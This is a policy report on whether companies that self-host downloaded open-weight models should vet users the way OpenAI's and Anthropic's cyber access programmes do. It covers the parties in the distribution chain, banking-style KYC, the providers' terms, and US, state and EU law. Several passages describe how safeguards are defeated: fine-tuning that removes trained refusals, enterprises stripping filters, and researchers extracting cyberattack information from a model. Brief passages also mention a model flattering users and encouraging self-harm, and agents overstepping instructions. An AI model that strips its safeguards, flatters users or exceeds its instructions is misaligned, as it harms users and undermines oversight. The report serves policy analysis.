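# Should Companies That Download Open-Weight AI Models Face the Same User Checks as Frontier Providers of Cyber Capabilities?

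## The question and the parties involved

A bank's security team that wants an AI model to look for flaws in the bank's own software can get one in two ways. The first is to apply to a frontier provider, a company that develops one of the most capable models and offers access to it. One such provider, OpenAI, runs a trusted-access programme that gives vetted users hacking and flaw-finding abilities that ordinary accounts do not get. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase among the early participants. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that BNY also had early access to a model of this kind from Anthropic, another frontier provider. To join OpenAI's programme, a company describes itself and the work it plans, and the person applying passes an identity check. OpenAI's application terms limit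 use to authorised defensive work by the company's own staff, require the company to report suspected misuse, and allow OpenAI to end its access.

The team can instead download a model. Many developers publish their models as files that anyone may copy from a public website, and by default nobody asks who is copying them or why. The bank installs the files on its own machines and uses the model on the same code. The bank accepts a licence but reports to nobody, and no outside party can switch the model off.

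The question is whether companies that download open-weight models should face checks like those frontier providers apply to their users. Providers check users because the ability to find a flaw in software is as useful to a thief as to a bank that wants to repair it. That is true however the user gets the model, so it seems arbitrary to check a bank when it uses a provider's model but not when it downloads one. But someone has to be able to carry out the checks, and it is not obvious who could do so once a developer has released the model. The answer also depends heavily on how close the downloadable models come to the restricted ones in capability.

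### What publishing the weights changes

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training sets these numbers, at great expense. Anyone with the file and suitable machines can then run the model by applying the arithmetic the weights specify to a text. In an open-weight model, the developer has published the weights. The term is narrower than "open-source", because the developer often keeps the training data and code private, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This makes little difference for user checks, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

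With hosted access, the weights stay on the host's servers, and users send requests through an account. The host can filter each request before it reaches the model, filter the answer before it reaches the user, log both, and close the account if the log shows misuse. Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on machines that one owns or rents, and it gives all of those controls to the company running the model. Companies often want this arrangement. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, lists as a principal advantage that prompts and data need not go to a third party. It also warns that a self-hosting company may lack the contractual and technical protections that come with many hosted services.

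Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer turn users away, because anyone with a copy can make another. It also can't see what users do with the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that customer checks, misuse monitoring and usage policies for closed models generally work through an API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a hosted model. A downloaded model has no such central point of control.

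The developer also cannot take the model back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, the company returned to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which, according to Casper and colleagues, is downloaded over three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for such files. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No order could shut off copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, though stopping further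 downloads does slow the spread (UK AI Security Institute, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*).

A company running its own copy of a model can leave out safeguards that sit outside it, such as the filters described above. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but further training on a small set of new examples, known as fine-tuning, can remove these refusals. Researchers have tried to harden models against such tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods of this type in minutes. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better. In joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the institute found it more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. It is less clear whether this would work for hacking.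 Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering training data can limit harmful abilities that are closely related to useful ones, and they give offensive hacking and defensive security as an example.

### The parties, and what each can see and stop

Several firms may stand between the people who train an open-weight model and the people who finally use it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes four roles from which someone might defeat controls on a running model: developer, deployer, end user and fine-tuner. The question of user checks also concerns the firms that supply the model file and the machines that run it. The parties, in the order the model passes between them, are the developer, the distributor, the compute host, the enterprise and the onward user.

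The developer has nearly all of its influence before release, when it chooses the training data, tests the model and decides whether to publish it. After release, it has only download figures and a licence. Licences can forbid particular uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can do much to enforce them. They cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. A developer that also offers its open model on its own servers has a host's full powers over customers who use it there, but these powers don't extend to people who downloaded the model.

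The distributor is the site that offers the model file for download. It can see download requests and can take a model down. Most downloads involve no user check, but a developer can choose to add one. Hugging Face's documentation page *Gated models* explains that a developer can require users to share their username and email address, and to answer further questions, before they get the files. Meta has done this for its Llama models. According to Meta's *Hugging Face* instructions, applicants fill in some details, accept the licence and wait for a review that can take a few days. Hugging Face grants access only to individual users, not to organisations, so an engineer at a bank would apply rather than the bank itself.

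A compute host rents out machines. If it rents out only the machines, it knows who is paying, how many machines they have and for how long, and it can end the rental, but it does not ordinarily monitor what the customer's software is doing. If it offers a model already installed, it is providing hosted access, even when the model's weights are public, and it can log and filter requests much as a frontier provider does. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), one of several proposals that would give compute hosts a formal role, examines whether they could verify identities, classify the workloads on their machines and account for the computing power each customer uses. An enterprise that owns enough hardware has no compute host.

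Distributors and compute hosts matter because regulators can find them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that ordinary companies would have to get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could reach all of these. That seems right for a company with neither the weights nor its own hardware, but less so for one that already has both. The article also concedes that facilities and customers outside US jurisdiction are harder to reach.

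The enterprise is the organisation that obtains the weights and runs them, for its own work or for its customers. If it chooses to monitor the model, it can see every request, every answer and, when the model operates other software, every action. It can refuse a user or shut the model down. It can also strip out the safeguards, deliberately or by careless retraining. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports a joint warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that such organisations may have to supply controls that a provider would otherwise run for them, because the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". Security then depends heavily on the enterprise's good will. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial service,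 but that this readiness held only if the deployer, which in self-hosting is the enterprise, cooperated.

The last party is the onward user, a person or firm outside the enterprise that uses the model through the enterprise's product or service. A small retailer that pays a security company to scan its website may be an onward user without knowing it. Onward users may not know which model the product runs on, and they control little beyond their own use. If the enterprise gives them the weights, it becomes a distributor and they become enterprises.

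### How banks check their customers

The frontier providers' checks borrow from banking. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the identity process for individuals in OpenAI's programme as including a government ID check and know-your-customer (KYC) screening, and KYC is the usual name for what banks must do before and after they take on a client. In the United States the rules come from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) groups them under four headings, but they are easier to follow as five steps. Suppose that a small company opens its first account. On the rules as FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explains them, this is roughly what happens:

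1. The bank identifies the customer, including the people behind the company: anyone who owns 25 per cent or more of it, and one person with real responsibility for running it. It collects each person's name, date of birth, address and an official identification number.
2. It verifies those identities. It may look at a passport or driving licence, compare the details with an independent source, or ask another bank for a reference. On who owns the company, it may rely on the company's word unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it.
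3. It establishes what the account is for, and builds a risk profile from the answer.
4. It monitors the account for suspicious transactions, and brings its information about the customer up to date when the risk calls for it.
5. It keeps records and reports. Identifying information stays on file until five years after the account closes, and the bank reports suspicious transactions to the authorities.

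A bank can complete the first three steps before the customer has moved any money. Monitoring requires an ongoing account, and the reports depend on what the monitoring finds. A February 2026 change ended the requirement that banks identify a company's owners again each time it opens another account. Banks may now limit this check to the first account, cases where new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and cases where their own risk procedures require it. This looser rule is tolerable because the bank already has a relationship with the customer and continues to monitor it.

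A download creates no such relationship, because the connection closes once the site has sent the file. At the time of download, a distributor could carry out the first two steps, ask about purpose and store the reply. It would then have nothing to monitor, and so almost nothing to report. The reply would also be less useful than it is to a bank, because the distributor couldn't compare it with what the customer later does.

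Other parties in the chain do have continuing relationships with their customers. A compute host bills its customers for as long as they rent, and an enterprise with a product has returning customers. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, sketches two schemes that rely on such relationships. In one, cloud companies check the AI developers who rent from them, and in the other, AI companies check the users of models with dangerous abilities.

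### Two readings of the question

The proposal that downloading companies should "face the same user checks" can mean that somebody should vet the company, or that the company should vet other people. Supporters and opponents can easily misunderstand each other, because the two duties fall on different parties and fail for different reasons.

On one reading of the question, someone else vets the enterprise, as a bank vets a new customer. A distributor, a compute host or perhaps a public authority does the checking, and the enterprise only has to answer truthfully. The example of the bank's security team suggests this reading, because the team was checked when it sought access through a frontier provider but not when it downloaded an open-weight model. As described above, the difficulty is that there is a customer to identify at the moment of download but no account to monitor. This kind of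 vetting also covers only the enterprise and not the people it serves, just as a bank opening an account for a shop finds out who owns the shop but does not ask who buys there.

If the enterprise is to vet others, its role is like that of a bank checking its customers. It would have to know which employees and onward users can reach the model's hacking capabilities, ask what they want them for, monitor what they do and keep a record. This is the literal reading of the question, because frontier providers carry out user checks rather than undergo them. The enterprise has a continuing relationship with the people it would check, but no outsider would notice if it did the job badly or not at all.

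Under its terms for vetted customers, OpenAI checks the company and then holds it responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials. The company may open the restricted functions only to staff with a valid need, and may not share or sell them to third parties without OpenAI's written consent. Without that consent, a bank in the programme has no onward users to vet. Anyone who wants identical treatment for downloaded models would, on the strictest view, be asking for a ban on onward use, which is much more restrictive than a duty to check users.

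What each reading of the question would require depends on the company. A bank that uses a downloaded model only on its own systems already knows its employees, so a duty to vet users would mostly mean deciding who may use the model and keeping logs. A security company that sells scanning services built on downloaded weights would have to vet every client under the same duty, and a check on the company alone would provide no information about those clients.

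## How frontier providers vet users of cyber capabilities

A provider that looks only at the text of a request, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", has to turn away many defenders or help some attackers. If it also knows who is asking and what work they do, it can refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives broadly this reason for checking users, and Anthropic has built a programme on the same idea. The terms that enterprises accept when they join such a programme are the closest existing precedent for the duty this report considers.

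### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it OpenAI's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its scale for rating dangerous abilities. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests and ran automated monitors for signs of suspicious activity. It warned that these measures might also affect people doing legitimate security work. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, users whose accounts were restricted by these measures could regain access to the model by joining Trusted Access. Individuals verified their identity online, and an enterprise could request access for its whole team. At that stage, OpenAI hoped very few users would need to join.

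Two months later OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By then it had trained GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses less security work, and reserved it for members who gave further proof that they were defenders. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not want to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It preferred objective criteria, such as KYC and identity checks, and meant to automate them over time. GPT-5.5-Cyber came next, and approved users had to adopt phishing-resistant sign-in from June, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

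In August OpenAI split the programme, now called Daybreak Access, into two levels named Blue and Red. Days earlier, the company had delayed another model, Astra, because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models, while Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models completed requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits (programs or methods that take advantage of a flaw). GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue, which removes OpenAI's filters around the model but not the refusals trained into it. GPT-5.6-Cyber,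 which requires Red, completed 95.0 per cent. The figures suggest that a company with Blue still gets very little help with breaking into systems. OpenAI chose these requests to be difficult, so the figures don't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work, such as analysing malware or testing a patch.

OpenAI has since tied the levels to the strength of the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red reduces them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model, OpenAI requires a separate approval in addition to Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

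### What applicants go through

An individual needs a paid plan and at least one hardware security key, a small device holding a login credential that can't be copied off it. OpenAI announced this requirement for 1 September 2026, but later gave existing members until 1 October. Persona, an identity-verification company, then runs the identity process for OpenAI. Besides the government ID and KYC checks, the process uses signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Biometric Update points out that the ID check ties a real person to the account when they join, but a verified account is worth stealing, so the hardware key protects it at every later login.

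A member who removes the key or switches off the extra account security can lose access and may have to verify again. Completing every step does not guarantee approval, and support staff cannot overrule a refusal or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and invited their owners to apply again.

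Companies apply through a different process, in which an owner or administrator gives OpenAI details of the organisation, a main contact, any existing relationship with OpenAI and the planned work. In the current application, *Request Daybreak Access*, the company must also disclose whether it is a government body or is doing the work for one. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona may then contact the applicant for a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of KYC, after which OpenAI reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable.

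After OpenAI approves a company, an owner there must still open access for chosen employees or for a chosen API project, a separately managed set of credentials for the company's programs. Companies with Red must also use single sign-on, so that employees log in through one central company system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. OpenAI thus vets the company, which then mostly decides for itself which employees get access.

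### What an enterprise promises OpenAI

A company that applies also accepts an addendum to its contract. The main text of the version OpenAI published in August 2026 has only six clauses. Besides the limits on purpose and sharing described earlier, they include other terms that are just as important to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement.

The company warrants that everything in its application is true, and it must tell OpenAI about material changes for as long as it uses the programme. A false answer or a failure to report a change in writing is a material breach of contract. The person who submits the form personally certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries and have authority to sign. These terms impose a continuing duty to keep the answers correct, which a single questionnaire at the time of download would not.

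The addendum makes the company responsible for the staff it gives access to, but does not require it to run background checks on them, train them, keep logs or review what they ask the model to do. The duty to report misuse is stricter. The company must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorised use, including use by its own staff for an unapproved purpose. The company reports to OpenAI, whereas a bank would report to the authorities.

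If someone uses the credentials in breach of the addendum and a third party suffers loss, the company must cover OpenAI's liabilities and legal costs, and the usual contractual limits on the company's liability do not apply. Government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to this clause are exempt. OpenAI owes no refund if it ends access, and it may demand more documents or add new conditions at its sole discretion.

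Several of these promises would make sense for a company that runs downloaded weights, provided that an outside party received them. The company could promise to describe its work truthfully, limit access to staff who need it, report misuse and pay for damage. The addendum would still be a poor template if copied word for word, because OpenAI can leave supervision of staff largely unwritten when requests pass through its own servers and it can monitor them. An agreement with a self-hosting company would have to spell out any duty to supervise.

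OpenAI has a partner programme for companies whose business is protecting others, including consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* says a partner can either build the model into a product that gives customers limited, curated output or have its own trained staff operate the model and give customers the results. In both cases, access to the model stays with the partner, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Depending on the work, safeguards can include identity checks, an agreed scope for each test, logging and human oversight.

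### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic was much more selective at first. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners through Project Glasswing. The same month, according to AppSec Santa (2026), Anthropic opened the Cyber Verification Program to security professionals whose legitimate work was being blocked by filters on its other models. In October it combined the two. The programme now covers Mythos models as well as the Opus and Sonnet families, and Glasswing members move to the highest of its three levels. It does not cover Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest model on general release, so approval apparently does not change Fable's safeguards.

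The levels, as set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, differ in the work they allow and in how many people at one organisation may do it:

| Level | Work it covers | Who may apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
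| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None set |

An organisation applying for Defense Access must verify its legal identity, describe its security work and attest to basic account security. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence that the applicant already does red-team work. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm that has neither needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past twelve months. A company's in-house team must name its leader, prove that the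 company has a serious security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check against an independent source, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

Anthropic's conditions cover more of a company's internal operations than OpenAI's addendum does. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use, restricts outbound network traffic and replaces API keys at least every seven days. An attestation is only a promise, but Anthropic enforces some of the conditions in software. If a company exceeds its user limit in the Console, the web interface where companies manage their API use, it loses access under the programme in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

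Anthropic also considers whom the applicant serves, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An earlier version of the page, from October, lists reasons Anthropic might turn an organisation down, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. These criteria require more judgement than the objective, increasingly automated checks that OpenAI described in April.

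Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs further approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts managed services, in which the firm's staff operate the model, review the results and pass on only finished work. It also accepts some defensive products if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers write their own instructions are not yet eligible.

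Both companies have therefore mostly avoided having to vet onward users. They let a security firm use the model to serve its clients but prevent those clients from directing the model themselves, so the clients need much less checking. An enterprise with downloaded weights could do the same, since it also controls what its customers can send to the model and what they get back.

### How vetting and monitoring work together

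Most of the checks described so far happen when someone joins or when their circumstances change. They establish who the user is, and sometimes whether the user is competent, but reveal little about what the user will do later. An approved company may have a dishonest employee, or may test a system without the owner's consent. Monitoring can detect such misuse, and it works better when the provider knows the user, because a request for a working exploit is normal from a professional testing team but worrying from an anonymous account.

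The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme with the way banks profile and monitor customers. In the post's comparison, offensive security work is the high-risk category and gets an extra layer of review.

Approved users remain under some of the same controls as everyone else. OpenAI may still block or slow requests that look too risky, or send them to a different model, even for customers with Red. Anthropic prohibits certain activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. By default, it also requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and people review what its automated systems flag.

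These requirements become harder to meet when another company hosts the model. Customers who use Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms must link their cloud accounts to the programme. On Google's platform, they must also switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support human review of safety flags, so in October Anthropic limited the programme there to organisations with an exemption from its data-retention rules. Even a developer that keeps its weights private needs the cooperation of the host and the customer to monitor use on another company's machines.

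Customers with sensitive code often object to leaving records with a provider, so OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to compromise. Under zero data retention, a provider agrees not to store a customer's requests and answers. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit these customers' access to its permissive models because it would see less of what they did. It now generally requires their API projects to use an extra layer called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic's earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. Some of them can now take part for internal work, and Anthropic is preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. That system may be the most useful precedent for self-hosting companies because it keeps safety records out of the provider's storage,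 although the model still runs as a hosted service.

Vetting and monitoring users also do nothing to stop a model from overstepping its instructions while working for an honest user. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards raise both this risk and the risk of misuse. It encourages customers to turn on automatic review of actions that need elevated permissions, and recommends running security work in environments isolated from production systems and the open internet.

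The available figures make it hard to judge how well this vetting works. OpenAI's membership numbers from April show that vetting can operate on a fairly large scale. It can also be quick. Anthropic's filters blocked the AppSec Santa author one morning, and the company granted approval that afternoon. Red Team reviews have been slower, and in October Anthropic was missing its two-week target because of high demand. None of this shows how many bad applicants the companies turned away or how often approved users misused the models, and one would need those numbers before recommending the same checks for anyone else. OpenAI tells applicants that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

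Nearly all of these conditions are the companies' own policy. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the identity checks, the levels, the hardware keys, the user limits and the restrictions on serving customers, and they can change them. The clear exception is Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews every new applicant in collaboration with the US government. The companies' motives may be mixed. *I'm Sorry Dave* could not determine whether Anthropic was acting out of concern for safety or to protect itself from liability, and OpenAI's indemnity clause plainly also protects OpenAI from liability. The contracts would allow a provider to sue a customer who broke the rules, but the provider rarely needs a court to stop the misuse, because it can withdraw access the same day and the customer has no copy of the model.

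## What the law requires of each party

No American statute in force requires frontier providers to check who uses their models to find or exploit software flaws, or requires enterprises to check who uses a model they have downloaded. European law obliges developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, and vetting users is one recognised way to do that, but the duty rarely extends beyond the developer. Older laws on computer misuse, negligence and bank security apply to an enterprise whichever model it runs.

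### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Section 3 requires the Treasury and two security agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing it more widely. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the president had declined less than two weeks earlier to sign a draft that differed substantively only in allowing the government 90 days.

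The order also provides for early release to "trusted partners", whom the developer may select together with the government. This is the closest the order comes to user vetting, and developers can decline to take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Open-weight developers publish models and download sites distribute them, so no agency could rely on the order to license either. The clause does not mention using a model, but nothing else in the order would support a licence for users.

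The government now runs a voluntary review of new models, and most of its details are secret. Tech Policy Press reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against restrictions on them. The same article calls the review voluntary in name only, since companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or some other intervention. If that is right, only developers that keep their weights private are under real pressure to submit models before release. The article is an opinion piece about a secretive programme, so it is weaker evidence than the text of the order. Either way, the review concerns developers, and enterprises that download models have no part in it.

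### The export directive to Anthropic

The licensing clause restricts only what the order itself authorises. Agencies kept their powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June, with safeguards that blocked certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without some of those safeguards, meant for a smaller group of institutions. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers then used Fable 5 to get information on how to carry out a cyberattack, and that this led to the directive. Anthropic replied that any sufficiently capable model, including its older Claude Opus 4.8, could have found the same flaw and produced an exploit.

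On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day, including Americans.

Two weeks later, in a letter dated 26 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. It was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added guardrails that send more security questions to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 returned to general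 sale the next day.

For eighteen days, the identity of a model's users had great legal importance in the United States, although no rule required Anthropic to establish it. If Anthropic had already known its customers' nationalities, it could have kept the Americans online. The government also began restoring access by approving particular users, which is a kind of vetting. But the directive was a prohibition addressed to one company about two models, and it set no standard for other providers. Other providers still noticed it. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had approved. A provider now has a strong practical reason to know its users but no statutory list of what to check. Whether the department could act similarly against published weights is a separate question of export law, and Khawam argues that such controls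 can work only at certain chokepoints.

### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, these developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model, and the report must include any general restrictions on the model's use. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney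 general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

SB 53 does not require developers to vet users, but it can make a developer's promise to do so enforceable. Section 22757.15 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If the framework commits the developer to vetting users of dangerous cyber capabilities, dropping the checks without amending the framework is a violation. The developer may amend the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

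The law has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that publishes a model above the threshold must file the same report as one that sells access. A bank that downloads the model ordinarily doesn't have to file a report, because it hasn't trained a model on that scale itself.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under both state laws a risk counts as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or property damage would come from a single incident. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.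 A model that helped thousands of criminals commit modest thefts might never come close to that threshold, although such thefts are a large part of what a provider's identity checks are meant to discourage.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and Congress has not passed any of them.

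The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan and others proposed the first in July. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* covers the July version and lists published frameworks, annual audits, incident reports and, for the very largest developers, continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, but no duty to vet users. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

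Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), releasing a model's weights is an example of a "substantial modification" when the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had sold access to a model and later decided to publish its weights would therefore have to issue a new transparency report. The commerce secretary could also suspend a developer's deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. This power applies to frontier developers, so a company that already had the weights and was not itself a frontier developer could apparently keep using them.

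It is unclear whether the definition of a frontier developer covers enterprises that retrain the models they download. The definition covers an entity that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a literal reading, a bank that fine-tunes a very large downloaded model might have trained a frontier model, because the original run counts towards the total. California's definition has nearly the same wording. A narrower reading that excludes the bank fits the sponsors' purpose better, because Franklin, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), described a bill aimed at only a "handful of companies". Even on the literal reading, a bank that kept the model for its own staff would owe no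 transparency report, because the bill defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A security firm that sold access to its retrained copy would owe one.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalising what the administration already does. The regulator could require user vetting indirectly, by approving a model on condition that only vetted users have access to it. For an open-weight model, that condition would amount to a refusal, because the developer cannot control who receives later copies.

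The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them, though most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Depending on the final wording, a developer might have to pay when a careless enterprise fails to control a model it downloaded. The developer would then have reason to ask more of the people who download its models, or to stop publishing them. This liability does not seem to cover deliberate misuse, which vetting mainly addresses, because such misuse is not an unintended action of the model.

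Hashim and colleagues mention no user-vetting duty in any of the bills, and no duties on companies that run somebody else's model. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs likewise describes requirements for frontier labs. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) described a proposal circulating in June as leaving most deployers outside its direct scope. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding catastrophic-risk duties for developers, but it expressly preserved their power to regulate deployers and users. The current bills leave stronger state laws in place. Under any of these proposals, a state could require enterprises to vet the users of models they download.

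### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of those with "systemic risk". A provider, in the Act, is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Article 51 presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

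Article 55 does not mention vetting users, but the Code of Practice does. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a way for providers to show that they comply. Signatories must always consider the risk that a model enables large-scale cyberattacks. Measure 5.1 lists staged access as one example of a mitigation, for instance by limiting API access to vetted users, widening access gradually, or not offering the weights for download at first. Vetting is formally optional, because a company can decline to sign and meet the law in some other way, and a signatory can choose other mitigations if they are adequate. But without vetting, a provider might struggle to show that it had done enough if its model is very good at hacking and its filters are easy to defeat.

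The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from only some of its obligations. Under Article 53(2), they do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators or supply information to companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of a powerful open-weight model must meet all the obligations in Article 55, even though it loses most of its means of mitigating risk once the model is released. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93, but a recall would do little about copies that others have already downloaded. The Commission accepts in its July 2025 guidelines that developers may verify users before download and keep the open-source exemption, provided that the checks do not discriminate unjustifiably.

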